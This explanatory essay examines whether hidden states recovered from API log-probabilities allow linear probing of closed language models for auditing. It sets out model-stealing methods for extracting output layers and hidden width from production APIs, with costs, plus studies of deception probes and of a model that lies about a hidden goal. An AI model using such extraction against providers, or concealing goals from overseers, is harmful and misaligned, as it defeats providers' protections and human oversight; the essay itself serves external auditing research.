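# Can hidden states recovered from logits be used to probe closed API models?

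## Hidden states, logits and linear probes

A linear probe is a simple classifier that uses the numbers inside a language model to predict a property of the text the model is processing, such as whether a statement is true or an answer is a lie. Researchers train probes on open models, whose weights (the learned parameters) anyone can download and run. The companies behind most of the strongest models keep the weights private and sell access through an API, a programming interface that accepts a prompt and returns text, so outsiders can't see the internal numbers. But some APIs also return scores for candidate next words, and these scores are a linear function of the model's last internal vector. An outsider who collects enough scores can recover that vector up to an unknown linear transformation. The exact way the vector turns into the scores determines whether the recovered version is good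 enough to train a probe on, and so to audit a closed model from outside.

### From a prompt to the next token

As an example, gpt-oss-120b, an open model whose dimensions appear in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), might receive the prompt "The Danube flows into the". A tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary of 201,088 entries. Each number is the index of a row in a learned table, and that row is a vector of 2,880 numbers.

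The model keeps one such vector for each token position and passes it through 36 layers. Each layer of a transformer (the network design that nearly all language models use) has two blocks. The attention block brings in information from earlier positions, so the vector at the final "the" can pick up something about the Danube. The feed-forward block then transforms each position's vector separately. Each block computes an update and adds it to the vector rather than overwriting it. The running sum is the residual stream, which *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026) likens to a "working memory" that accumulates information from layer to layer.

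After the last layer comes the final normalization. The simpler of the two usual kinds is RMSNorm, which Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, write as

RMSNorm(x) = x / √(ε + mean(x²))

with ε a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Whatever length x had before, it now has length √h, where h is the hidden width, the number of entries in the vector (so about 54 for h = 2,880). Many models then multiply each entry by a learned gain, and some add a learned offset. What comes out at the last position of the prompt is the final hidden state, g.

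The model multiplies g by its output matrix W, which has one row of h numbers for each of the l tokens in the vocabulary:

z = Wg

Entry z_i is the dot product of row i with g. This raw score is the token's logit. For the Danube prompt one would expect the row for "Black" to give a high logit and the row for "spoon" a low one. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

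p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j), or p = softmax(z) for short.

The serving software draws a token from p, appends it to the prompt and runs the model again. A reply of 200 tokens therefore involves 200 final hidden states, one for each step.

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) writes the whole model as softmax(W·g(prompt)) and leaves the computation of g unspecified. This formula assumes an architecture that not every model has. Gemma 4, one of Google's open models, applies a tanh function to its logits before the softmax, so they are linear in g only after the tanh is inverted. Kadav, Flores and colleagues (2026) had to account for this when they compressed Gemma 4's output layer in *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization*.

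The relative sizes of h and l matter a lot to an outsider. Across 18 open models in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026), h ranges from 2,880 to 8,192. Vocabularies have grown faster than widths. Carlini and colleagues give 32,000 tokens for the original LLaMA and about 100,000 for GPT-4. The figures below for GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B come from *VASAE* (2026), a paper on naming the directions inside a model's vectors, and the ratios are calculated from those figures.

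| Model | Hidden width h | Vocabulary l | l / h | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 768 | 50,257 | 65 | *VASAE* |
| LLaMA 65B | 8,192 | 32,000 | 4 | Carlini and colleagues |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 128,256 | 31 | *VASAE* |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2,880 | 201,088 | 70 | OpenAI |

In every row, the model produces far more scores than there are numbers in g. The scores are therefore heavily redundant, and an outsider can recover W and g (up to the unknown transformation) only because of that redundancy. Companies rarely publish these figures for closed models.

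### Log-probabilities and the missing constant

An API that returns scores usually returns log-probabilities, the logarithms of the p_i, in place of logits. Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula gives

log p_i = z_i − log Σ_j exp(z_j)

The second term does not depend on i, so at any one step, every token's log-probability equals its logit minus the same constant. This constant changes from step to step.

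Log-probabilities can't be used to detect a constant added to every logit. For example, with a vocabulary of three tokens, logits of 2, 1 and 0 give log-probabilities of about −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41. Logits of 12, 11 and 10 give the same log-probabilities, because adding 10 to every logit multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels when the probabilities are normalized.

The remedy is to stop asking for the constant. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, subtract from each log-probability the mean over the whole vocabulary. In the example the mean is −1.41, and the subtraction leaves 1, 0 and −1. Centring either set of logits also leaves 1, 0 and −1. In matrix form, let C be the l × l matrix that subtracts the mean from a vector. Then

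C log p = Cz = (CW)g

which is the old equation with CW in place of W. CW is simply W after subtracting the average row from every row. The outsider still has a linear function of g, and all the machinery that needs one still works.

Nobody can learn the average row of W from probabilities. Kadav and colleagues note that subtracting the same vector from every row of W leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. They checked this on real models and found that the shifted and original output layers agreed to within a divergence of about 10⁻⁹, which is rounding error.

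Centring loses a direction of g only if moving g along that direction changes all l logits by exactly the same amount, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. Because l is much larger than h, a random W would almost never have such a direction. A trained W is not random, so it could have one, and this is worth checking on open models.

An outsider who has scores for only part of the vocabulary can still remove the constant, either by choosing a fixed set of tokens and subtracting their mean score, or by subtracting one reference token's log-probability from the rest. Both work because log p_i − log p_j equals z_i − z_j.

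### Training a linear probe

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, define the standard linear probe as a logistic regression on the residual stream at one layer and one token. For a vector x it computes

P(property present) = σ(w·x + b)

where w is a list of h weights, b is an offset and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Everything the probe can pick up must therefore show in a weighted sum of the entries of x.

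Training a linear probe requires prompts with known labels. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-Instruct factual statements about topics such as cities, inventors and chemical elements. They told the models to judge the statements honestly, deceptively, or without specifying either. The label was the model's own answer, "True" or "False". For each prompt, they saved the residual-stream vector at the last token before the answer. This position is the usual choice because tokens can't attend to later ones, so only the last token can draw on the whole prompt. They rescaled every entry to a common mean and spread, fitted w on 5,000 balanced examples, used 1,000 more for validation and measured accuracy on another 5,000. They also held out whole topics so that a probe could not succeed by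 memorizing vocabulary.

The held-out set is essential because a probe can fit its training prompts perfectly even when the labels are random. A probe on vectors of 4,096 entries has 4,097 parameters, which is enough to fit any labels on up to 4,097 prompts in general position.

Researchers often report AUROC as well as accuracy. AUROC is the probability that the probe scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used it in a control that every probing study should have. They trained four kinds of probe on the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B to separate true from false statements about animals, and all four reached 1.0. When they replaced the model's weights with random numbers and trained the probes again, the scores fell to between 0.50 and 0.58. This shows that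 the original probes relied on information that training had put into the hidden states.

### What probes find, and what accuracy means

Auditors care most about truthfulness and deception, and probes for both have done well on open models. Bao and colleagues used truthfulness probes to decide which of a model's answers to keep. Probes can also target private information. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed images to models that handle both pictures and text, and asked a yes-or-no question about one object. They could still read most attributes of the other objects from the hidden states, and they worry that sensitive data about users might leak in the same way.

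*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) shows both the appeal of such probes and the trouble with them. Kumar trained probes on four sizes of Gemma 3, from 1 to 27 billion parameters. In his simplest dataset, the model answered 1,000 factual questions twice, once when told to be honest and once when told to lie. He used 60% of the examples for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing. The best probe for each size reached an AUROC of at least 0.998 and an accuracy of about 98%.

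The probe detected the instruction to lie, or perhaps some intention that the instruction set off, rather than the lie itself. In 29 to 41% of the supposedly deceptive examples, the model had given the right answer despite the instruction, and the probe scored those examples just as high as the real lies. On a different dataset of deception, the probe for the largest model scored 0.147, much worse than guessing. Requests to answer in the style of a pirate or a poet also worsened the probes' performance, although training on a few such styles reversed most of the decline, even for styles absent from the training data.

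Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) had found the same problem earlier in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*. Their probe scored 82% on the benchmark that supplied its training data and 54% on eight other datasets, where random guessing would score 50%. Training on more than 40 datasets brought accuracy on unfamiliar tasks to about 70%. A high held-out score is therefore weak evidence that a probe will be useful to an auditor, unless the test prompts differ from the training prompts in the same ways that prompts in real use will.

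A probe can read information that the model does not use. It shows that a property correlates with some weighted sum of the entries of x, but the later computation may ignore that sum. Fedzechkina and colleagues note that probing measures whether information is available, not whether it has a causal effect, and Long and colleagues concede that their own probes cannot prove how a model arrives at a deceptive answer. To show that the model uses the information, a researcher has to change the vector along the probe's direction, run the rest of the computation, and see whether the output changes. Anyone with the weights can do this, but an API accepts only text, so an outsider with a perfect copy of g would have no way to put an altered version back into the model.

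The distinction blurs somewhat at the final hidden state, because only W and the softmax come after it. Any change in g changes some token's probability, except along the rare direction that centring removes. In that weak sense, the model uses all of g. But the change in probability may be tiny, or affect only tokens the model is very unlikely to produce, and it would be a stretch to call a property "used" on that basis.

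Internal vectors can reveal things that the text does not. Hollinsworth and colleagues offer the most persuasive example so far. They compared two models that both deny having a certain hidden goal, though only one has it. With the reasoning removed, the transcripts have the same structure and the text gives no clue to which model is lying. A probe separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 99.5%. However, the probe was a small transformer, not a linear probe, and it read six layers and many tokens at once. The logits give an outsider only the last vector at each step.

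### The question, and three meanings of "permit"

An outside auditor can write prompts, label them and collect log-probabilities, but cannot save g. The auditor could instead estimate g for each prompt from the log-probabilities alone and fit a logistic regression to the estimates. The question is whether this probe would do what an insider's probe on the real g would do. Finlayson and colleagues argued in 2024 that providers should regard the leak of information through log-probabilities as a feature, because it lets customers check for unannounced changes to a model. Probing would extend these checks from which model is running to what its internal state contains.

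Asking whether recovered states permit probing a closed API model raises three questions, and a yes to one does not imply a yes to the others. One is whether probing is mathematically possible for an auditor who has exact log-probabilities for as many tokens and prompts as needed. Because the logits have the form z = Wg, linear algebra answers most of this question without experiments.

Only experiments can show whether the recovered states are informative. The last hidden state might hold little information about honesty by the time the model is about to output a token. Or it might hold plenty, but a classifier could get all of it directly from the log-probabilities, which would make recovering g unnecessary.

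Whether anyone can do this today depends on the scores that providers return, and on their precision and price. Fedzechkina and colleagues note that many APIs for leading models expose the top 20 tokens at each step. But even a model as narrow as gpt-oss-120b has 2,880 unknown numbers in every g.

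## Recovering the output layer and estimating the hidden state

Because the logits are redundant, an outsider can recover the output matrix W from many prompts and then estimate the final hidden state g for any single prompt. Both steps use ordinary linear algebra, and both results differ from the true values by the same unknown transformation.

### Why logit vectors fill so few dimensions

Suppose a toy model has a vocabulary of four tokens and a hidden width of 2, and the rows of its output matrix are (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (1, −1). If the hidden state is (2, 1), the logits are 2, 1, 3 and 1. For any hidden state, the third logit is the sum of the first two and the fourth is the first minus the second, so every logit vector this model can produce lies on a plane in four-dimensional space.

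The same holds at full size. Wg is a weighted sum of the h columns of W, with the entries of g as the weights, so every logit vector lies in the subspace that those columns span. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) states this in matrix form. A matrix made by stacking the logit vectors from any number of prompts has rank (the number of linearly independent rows) at most h. Researchers call this the softmax bottleneck and first studied it as a limit on the probability distributions a model can express. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (2025) credits two papers from 2024 with showing that it also leaks information about models behind APIs.

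*Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) proves that log-probabilities have rank at most h + 1, because at each step normalisation shifts every token's logit by the same amount, which can add one direction to the h that logits span. Centring removes that direction, so when the scores come from log-probabilities, W below stands for the centred matrix CW.

### Reading off the width and the output layer

The outsider sends n prompts, with n somewhat larger than h, and places the n logit vectors as the columns of an l × n matrix Q. Let H be the h × n matrix whose columns are the corresponding hidden states, which the outsider can't see. Then Q = WH.

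The singular value decomposition factors any matrix as

Q = UΣVᵀ

The columns of U are perpendicular directions in logit space, ordered by how strongly the data vary along them. The singular values, on the diagonal of Σ, measure that variation. V gives each prompt's weight on each direction. If Q has rank h, exactly h singular values are nonzero, so the outsider learns h by counting the nonzero values.

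In practice, rounding leaves the other singular values tiny instead of zero, so Carlini and colleagues looked for the largest ratio between one singular value and the next. They tried this on Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048. The number of sizeable singular values grew with each prompt until it reached 2,048, and further prompts added no more.

The output layer comes out of the same computation. Keep the h large singular values and the matching columns of U and V, and multiply both sides on the right by V. The columns of V are perpendicular and have length 1, so VᵀV cancels, and

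UΣ = QV = W(HV) = WG, where G = HV

The outsider knows U and Σ, and therefore WG, but doesn't know G, because G depends on the hidden states in H. G must be invertible, since UΣ has rank h.

More logits would not isolate W, because for any invertible matrix S, the output matrix WS and the hidden state S⁻¹g produce exactly the same logits as W and g. Carlini and colleagues prove that an outsider with only logits can't recover a transformer's W exactly. The final normalization narrows the choice of S, in principle to a rotation, but Finlayson and colleagues calculated in 2025 that narrowing it this far takes on the order of h² prompts instead of h.

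A simpler method is to pick h prompts whose logit vectors are linearly independent and use those vectors as the columns of WG. G is then the matrix of hidden states for those h reference prompts, which makes it easier to interpret. The singular value decomposition works better in practice because it uses all n prompts, which averages out some of the rounding error.

### Estimating the hidden state for a new prompt

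A new prompt gives a new logit vector z = Wg. The outsider knows z and WG, and looks for a vector ĝ that satisfies

(WG)ĝ = z

This is a system of l equations in h unknowns. Least squares finds the ĝ that brings the two sides closest together. Writing M for WG, the solution is

ĝ = (MᵀM)⁻¹Mᵀz

Since z = Wg = MG⁻¹g, the factor MᵀM cancels and leaves

ĝ = G⁻¹g

This result can be derived without an experiment, assuming only exact logits of the form Wg and a matrix M of rank h. With M = UΣ, the formula simplifies to ĝ = Σ⁻¹Uᵀz, so once the outsider has the scores, estimating the hidden state for each new prompt takes one matrix multiplication.

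In the toy model, suppose the outsider's two reference prompts have hidden states (1, 1) and (1, −1). Their logit vectors are (1, 1, 2, 0) and (1, −1, 0, 2). The logits for the new prompt, (2, 1, 3, 1), equal 1.5 times the first vector plus 0.5 times the second, so ĝ = (1.5, 0.5). This contains the same information as the true hidden state, (2, 1), but its coordinates are the weights on the two reference prompts.

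Recovered states are useful for probing because G is the same for every prompt. G depends only on the original collection of prompts, and the outsider computes WG once and reuses it. If two prompts have hidden states g₁ and g₂, their recovered states differ by G⁻¹(g₁ − g₂), so prompts with equal hidden states get equal recovered states. A labelled set of recovered states is therefore the labelled set an insider would have, with every hidden state multiplied by G⁻¹.

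An auditor could accidentally lose this consistency by running a fresh decomposition on each batch of prompts. Each decomposition would give a different G, so a probe fitted to one batch would produce nonsense on the next. The auditor would also have to start again if the provider changed W, and could detect that change from a large residual in the least-squares fit.

An auditor can skip recovering W. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) proves that subtracting one reference token's log-probability from those of h other tokens gives h differences that are a linear transformation of g. These differences are already a recovered state, and G⁻¹ is the matrix made of the h tokens' rows of W, each minus the reference token's row. The auditor only has to use the same tokens for every prompt and choose tokens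 whose rows are independent.

To test how much information survives the compression, Nazir and colleagues also fed such vectors to a neural network that reconstructs a hidden prompt from the target model's outputs. Using one generation step, it recovered 24.3% of the prompts to Llama 2 Chat exactly, against 17.0% for an earlier method that used the whole probability vector. For the base version of Llama 2, the figures were 27.0% and 26.6%. The compression evidently discarded little that the network needed. But a linear probe is far less powerful than this network, so the result doesn't establish that a probe could extract as much.

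### What researchers recovered in 2024

Carlini and colleagues tested the recovery on six open models, where they could compare the result with the true weights.

| Model | True width | Recovered width | Error in W |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 757 ± 1 | 4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 1,599 ± 1 | 6 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 2,047 ± 1 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 4,096 ± 1 | 4 × 10⁻⁵ |
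| LLaMA 7B | 4,096 | 4,096 ± 2 | 8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| LLaMA 65B | 8,192 | 8,192 ± 2 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |

The error is the root-mean-square difference between the true W and the recovered matrix, after the researchers used the true W to find the best linear transformation between them. For comparison, a randomly initialized matrix would have an error of about 2 × 10⁻². The experiment confirms that the recovery works up to G, but an outsider couldn't use this method to find G because the alignment requires the true W.

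The only real error was for GPT-2 Small. Carlini and colleagues collected its final hidden states on 10,000 queries and found that they varied in only 757 directions at the default precision. At higher precision, all 768 directions appeared, but the smallest dozen or so singular values were far below the rest. The model therefore has a nominal width of 768 but an effective rank of 757, the number of directions that can be distinguished from rounding error.

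A direction can be weak because g varies little along it or because W turns changes along it into only small changes in the logits. An outsider sees only the combined effect. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026), which analyses output matrices without running the models, treats the decay of W's singular values as a measure of how many independent directions a model can use to choose among tokens. If a property were encoded only in GPT-2 Small's eleven weakest directions, an insider with precise activations might find it, but a probe on the recovered states would miss it.

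With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues then tested five of its production models. They extracted the complete output layers of ada and babbage for about $4 and $12. The models' widths were 1,024 and 2,048, and the errors in W were 5 × 10⁻⁴ and 7 × 10⁻⁴. For two versions of GPT-3.5, they recovered only the width, which OpenAI confirmed and asked them not to publish. They estimated that extracting the output layer would cost about $2,000 for the cheaper version and $8,000 for the other, but did not extract either. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response.

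At about the same time, Finlayson and colleagues collected nearly 6,000 output vectors from another version of GPT-3.5. Their method had given the correct width for several small Pythia models. On GPT-3.5, the singular values dropped between positions 4,600 and 4,650, but the researchers guessed that the true width was 4,096. They reasoned that widths are usually powers of two and that faulty outputs would inflate the count. With 504 corrupted vectors, a width of 4,096 would look like 4,600.

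That guess is weaker than the measurement. OpenAI's babbage-002 and gpt-oss-120b have widths of 1,536 and 2,880, neither of which is a power of two. A width of 4,608 (9 × 512) would fit the measured range even if no outputs were corrupted. The examples below use 4,096 for convenience, but the argument would be the same for 4,608.

### How many scores each prompt needs

The outsider needs only some of the logits for a new prompt. In the toy model, the first two logits determine the others. In general, the equations use only the rows of WG for tokens whose scores the outsider has, and the solution is unique if those rows have rank h. This requires at least h logits, or h + 1 log-probabilities, because one log-probability must be subtracted from the others to cancel the shared constant.

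Finlayson and colleagues used this in 2024 to obtain full outputs with fewer API calls. Once they know the subspace, about h scores determine the rest. For an API like GPT-3.5's at the time, they estimated that this would cut the number of calls per full output from at least 20,000 to about 800. Finding the subspace first would cost roughly $500, or $2,700 if the API's answers varied between identical requests.

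Computing ĝ from only h tokens, the minimum, is fragile. Nazir and colleagues got better results from a random set of h + 100 tokens than from the first h in the vocabulary, probably because some of the first h tokens have nearly dependent rows. When two rows are almost the same, the second score adds little information, and small errors in the scores become large errors in ĝ.

To build a training set of 5,000 prompts, the size that Long and colleagues used for their truthfulness probes, an auditor would need about 20.5 million log-probabilities from a model with h = 4,096, or 4,096 for each prompt. The vocabulary size has little effect on this total at this stage.

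An API that shows 20 log-probabilities per step falls far short. Twenty scores give 19 differences, and so 19 linear equations for 4,096 unknowns. Infinitely many vectors satisfy them. The usual way to pick one is to take the solution of minimum length. Let A be the 19 × h matrix of differences between rows of WG, and y the 19 differences between scores. Then

ĝ_min = Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹y

This vector is the projection of ĝ onto the 19-dimensional space that the rows of A span. It matches ĝ exactly within that space and is zero in the other 4,077 dimensions.

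In the toy model, let G be the identity matrix for simplicity, and suppose the API shows only the top two tokens, the third and the first, with logits of 3 and 2. Their rows differ by (0, 1) and their logits by 1, so the outsider learns that the second entry of g is 1. The minimum-length solution is (0, 1), but the true g is (2, 1), so the first entry is lost.

How badly this hurts a probe depends on its weight vector. If the probe's direction lies in the 19-dimensional space spanned by the differences between the visible tokens' output vectors, the 20 scores are enough. A random direction has on average 19/4,096 of its squared length in that space, or about 0.5%. The space also changes with the visible tokens from prompt to prompt, so two minimum-length solutions may differ because the hidden states differ or only because the API returned different tokens. In addition, the shortest solution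 in the recovered coordinates isn't generally the shortest in the true ones, because G distorts lengths.

The 20 scores provide slightly more information than 19 equations. Every other token must score below the twentieth, which gives one inequality per token, and the total probability left for those tokens gives one nonlinear equation. Once WG is known, these constraints confine ĝ to a smaller region, but generally not to a single point. An auditor could also favour solutions that resemble the fully recovered states of earlier prompts. This would give a more plausible guess, but the missing entries would be inferred from those prompts rather than measured for this one.

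An outsider can sometimes learn more scores than an API displays. *Language Model Inversion* (2023) describes how to reconstruct full next-token distributions from interfaces that return only a few probabilities or none. Carlini and colleagues measured the accuracy of several such methods. When the interface returned five log-probabilities, the best method matched the true logits to 23 bits; when it returned only the chosen token, the best method matched them to 18 bits. These reconstructions depended on controls for adjusting individual tokens' scores, so a display limit of 20 scores prevents recovery only where customers lack such controls or the controls are too restricted.

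### Rounding, noise and capped logits

Everything above assumes that the logits equal Wg exactly. If each logit has an independent error of typical size e, entry k of the recovered state ĝ = Σ⁻¹Uᵀz has an error of about e/s_k, where s_k is the kth singular value. The entry itself has a typical size of 1/√n across the n prompts of the original collection, so the outsider can read direction k only if s_k is well above e√n. As the error grows, the directions with the smallest singular values become unreadable first.

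Where the rounding happens matters more than how coarse it is. If a provider stores W in 4 bits per weight, W becomes a slightly different matrix, but it still has h columns, and an outsider recovers the rounded version. Carlini and colleagues ran LLaMA 7B at 16, 8 and 4 bits and recovered the same width each time with the same number of queries. Rounding in earlier layers changes g but not the equation z = Wg. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) reports that rounding all the linear-layer weights of a 28-layer model to an 8-bit format changed the logits by as much as one unit. An auditor of such a model would recover the hidden states of the rounded model, which is the one customers use.

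Rounding the logits has a different effect, because it happens after W is applied. In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues infer from the digits of API log-probabilities that GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0 used 32-bit logits, whereas GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 used BF16, a 16-bit format with only two or three significant digits. In BF16, neighbouring numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so a logit of that size can be wrong by about 0.06. An error this small is harmless when predicting the next word, but it could make a probe fail if the property lies in a weak direction. Having logits for many more than h tokens helps, because least squares then averages the errors.

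API log-probabilities also vary between identical requests, as *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* notes. One cause is that different software or hardware can round intermediate results differently. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* compared two standard implementations of attention in BF16 and found that the largest logit change averaged 2.08, enough to alter the top token on 8% of prompts. If all the scores for a prompt arrive in one response, the auditor still recovers a hidden state that the model actually computed. But an auditor who collects the scores over several responses may mix two hidden states and recover a vector that matches neither. Finlayson and colleagues had this problem with OpenAI's API in 2024. The same prompt seemed to return one of a small set of outputs, and they had to tell these apart before combining scores.

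A provider can deliberately add noise to the logits. Carlini and colleagues found that Gaussian noise increases the error in the recovered W but also makes the outputs less useful. They also describe appending extra columns to W and multiplying them by random numbers, so that GPT-2 Small appears to be 1,024 wide. This would hide the true width, but it would do less to stop a probe, which could learn to ignore the random directions if it had enough training data. The auditor would need about 1,024 scores per prompt instead of 768.

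Capping, the tanh step in models such as Gemma 4, causes a more awkward problem. The logits become

z = c·tanh(Wg/c)

for some constant c. These logits no longer lie in an h-dimensional subspace. Someone with the actual logits and the value of c could invert the tanh and proceed as before. Log-probabilities don't allow this directly, because the outsider doesn't know the constant that separates them from the logits, and the inverse of tanh gives the wrong answer if the constant is wrong. Centring doesn't help either, since the capped scores are not a linear function of g. In principle the outsider could treat the constant as one more unknown per prompt and search for the value that brings the uncapped vector back into a common subspace. An open model with capped logits would be a good place to test this.

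It may sometimes be possible to recover the missing constant. Chen and Gong (2026) show in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* that when an interface adds a customer's adjustment to a logit, the rounding depends on the logit's actual size, and that this size can be inferred from the choice of token alone. They checked the effect on 11 open models. On one small model they recovered the whole 512 × 64 output matrix up to an invertible transformation, with errors of about 10⁻⁶ or less. This included the average row, which cannot be recovered from probabilities. Their experiments used open models and open serving software, not a commercial API. An auditor of an ordinary model has little use for the average row, because the centred matrix already gives ĝ. For a capped model, however, the auditor could use the actual size of the logits to find the missing constant.

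To block the method, a provider could go further and put a nonlinear step between two wide output layers, so that the scores have no low-dimensional linear structure to find. Carlini and colleagues suggest this defence but point out that the last layer would then grow with the square of the vocabulary size.

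## What the unknown linear transformation allows and forbids

With enough scores, an outsider can recover ĝ = G⁻¹g for every prompt but doesn't know G. In principle, this doesn't affect a linear probe trained from scratch on the recovered states, because the probe's weights can absorb G. But not knowing G impairs methods that depend on lengths or angles, and it prevents the outsider from reusing a probe trained on another model.

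### Why a linear probe can absorb G

Suppose an insider has a probe with weights w and offset b on the true hidden states. Consider an outsider's probe with weights v = Gᵀw and the same offset. Its score for any prompt is

v·ĝ + b = (Gᵀw)ᵀ(G⁻¹g) + b = wᵀGG⁻¹g + b = w·g + b

G cancels, so the two probes give the same score on every prompt, including unseen ones. They therefore make the same errors and have the same accuracy and AUROC. Conversely, for any probe v on the recovered states, the weights w = (Gᵀ)⁻¹v give the same scores on the true states. Honest and deceptive prompts can therefore be separated by a flat boundary in the recovered states exactly when they can be in the true ones.

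This result is derived and assumes that G is invertible and the recovered states are exact. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) gives the same rule for any invertible change of coordinates. It adds that a probe with an offset can also compensate for a constant vector added to every state.

The outsider knows neither G nor w, so can't calculate Gᵀw and has to find v by training. Least squares and logistic regression both choose the weights that minimise a loss, and without a penalty that loss depends only on the scores and the labels. The insider and outsider can produce the same sets of scores, so their lowest possible loss is the same. If only one set of scores reaches that minimum, their probes are equivalent.

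Linear discriminant analysis also gives the same predictions in the recovered coordinates. Its weights come from the formula w = K⁻¹d, where d is the difference between the two classes' mean states and K is the within-class covariance. In the recovered coordinates, d becomes G⁻¹d and K becomes G⁻¹K(G⁻¹)ᵀ, so the formula gives GᵀK⁻¹d, which is Gᵀw.

All of this requires enough labelled prompts to determine a single weight vector. With fewer prompts than h, infinitely many weight vectors fit the labels perfectly. Least-squares software usually returns the shortest of them, and which one is shortest depends on the coordinates. Logistic regression has a similar problem whenever a flat boundary separates the classes perfectly. The loss then keeps falling as the weights grow, and gradient descent moves towards the boundary with the widest margin, but G changes margins because they are distances.

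Probing studies often have too few prompts to rule out a perfect boundary between the classes. Long and colleagues trained on 5,000 examples, and their Llama model has a width of 4,096. Even with random labels, a perfect boundary almost always exists until the number of prompts reaches about twice the number of weights, here over 8,000. With a training set of ordinary size, the best possible probes for insider and outsider are therefore still equivalent, but the two may not arrive at the same probe if they train without a penalty.

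Any training method whose scores don't depend on G will give almost every new prompt the same score if it is trained on fewer than h prompts. For any two new states outside the span of the training states, some invertible matrix leaves every training state in place and moves the first new state onto the second, so the method has to score them equally. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, prove a related result about measures of how alike two networks' representations are. If a measure is unchanged by every invertible linear transformation, it gives the same value for all full-rank representations that are at least as wide as the number of examples.

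### A worked example

In a model of width 2, G⁻¹ could be the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (0, 1). If the insider's probe is w = (1, −1) with no offset, the outsider's equivalent is v = Gᵀw = (0.5, −1.5).

| Prompt | True state g | Recovered state ĝ | Insider's score | Outsider's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (2, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| B | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | −1 | −1 |
| C | (0.3, 0.1) | (0.7, 0.1) | 0.2 | 0.2 |

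The scores agree, but the angle between the states changes. The true states of A and B are perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of 0. The recovered states have a cosine similarity of 2/(2√2), or about 0.71, which is an angle of 45 degrees. An outsider who relied on cosines would conclude that the model represents two unrelated prompts similarly.

Now suppose A and B are the only labelled examples, and both sides build a difference-of-means probe. This simple and popular method subtracts one class's mean from the other's to get the weight vector and puts the threshold halfway between the means. The insider's weights are (1, −1) and the midpoint is (0.5, 0.5), so C scores (1, −1)·(−0.2, −0.4) = 0.2 and falls on A's side. The outsider subtracts (1, 1) from (2, 0) and also gets (1, −1), but the midpoint is (1.5, 0.5), so C scores (1, −1)·(−0.8, −0.4) = −0.4 and falls on B's side. C's nearest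 neighbour also changes from A to B, for the same reason.

The outsider's difference vector equals G⁻¹ times the insider's, so it is correct as a difference vector. The error comes from using it as a set of weights, because weights transform by Gᵀ instead. Yao and colleagues prove that in two or more dimensions, no conversion between the two kinds of vector works in all coordinate systems without an agreed way to measure lengths and angles.

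An L2 penalty, which discourages long weight vectors, causes a similar disagreement. In the true coordinates, the probes (1, −1) and (1, 1) both have a squared length of 2, so they receive the same penalty. In the recovered coordinates they become (0.5, −1.5) and (0.5, 0.5), with squared lengths of 2.5 and 0.5. The first probe's penalty is now five times the second's, which biases the outsider towards the second probe for reasons unrelated to the data.

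### Which methods survive

The table extends these results to other common methods. The last column applies when both the insider and the outsider first whiten their states, as the next subsection explains.

| Method | Unaffected by G? | Same for both sides after whitening? |
|---|---|---|
| Linear separability | Yes | Yes |
| Least squares or logistic regression, no penalty | Yes, if the data fix a unique fit | Yes |
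| Linear discriminant analysis | Yes, if the covariance is invertible | Yes |
| Checking whether two differences are parallel | Yes | Yes |
| L2-penalised probe | No | Yes |
| Difference-of-means probe | No | Yes |
| Cosine similarity and nearest neighbours | No | Yes |
| Sparse-autoencoder features | No | Yes, up to a rotation |
| Principal components | No | No, whitening removes them |
| Single coordinates | No | No |

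A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, in the hope that each direction represents one recognisable feature. Yao and colleagues point out that the dictionary could be transformed along with the states, leaving every feature's activation unchanged. But training minimises the squared distance between the original and rebuilt states, and only rotations preserve that distance for every possible error. An outsider who trains an autoencoder on recovered states may therefore find different features.

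Principal components, the directions in which data vary most, can arise entirely from G. If the true states in the example vary equally in all directions, they have no leading component. The recovered states would still appear to have one, near the direction (1, 0.24), with almost seven times the variance of the other component.

Analyzing single coordinates fails because each entry of ĝ is a mixture of all the entries of g. An insider might notice that entry 1,700 of g is unusually large on certain prompts, but the outsider has no corresponding entry in ĝ.

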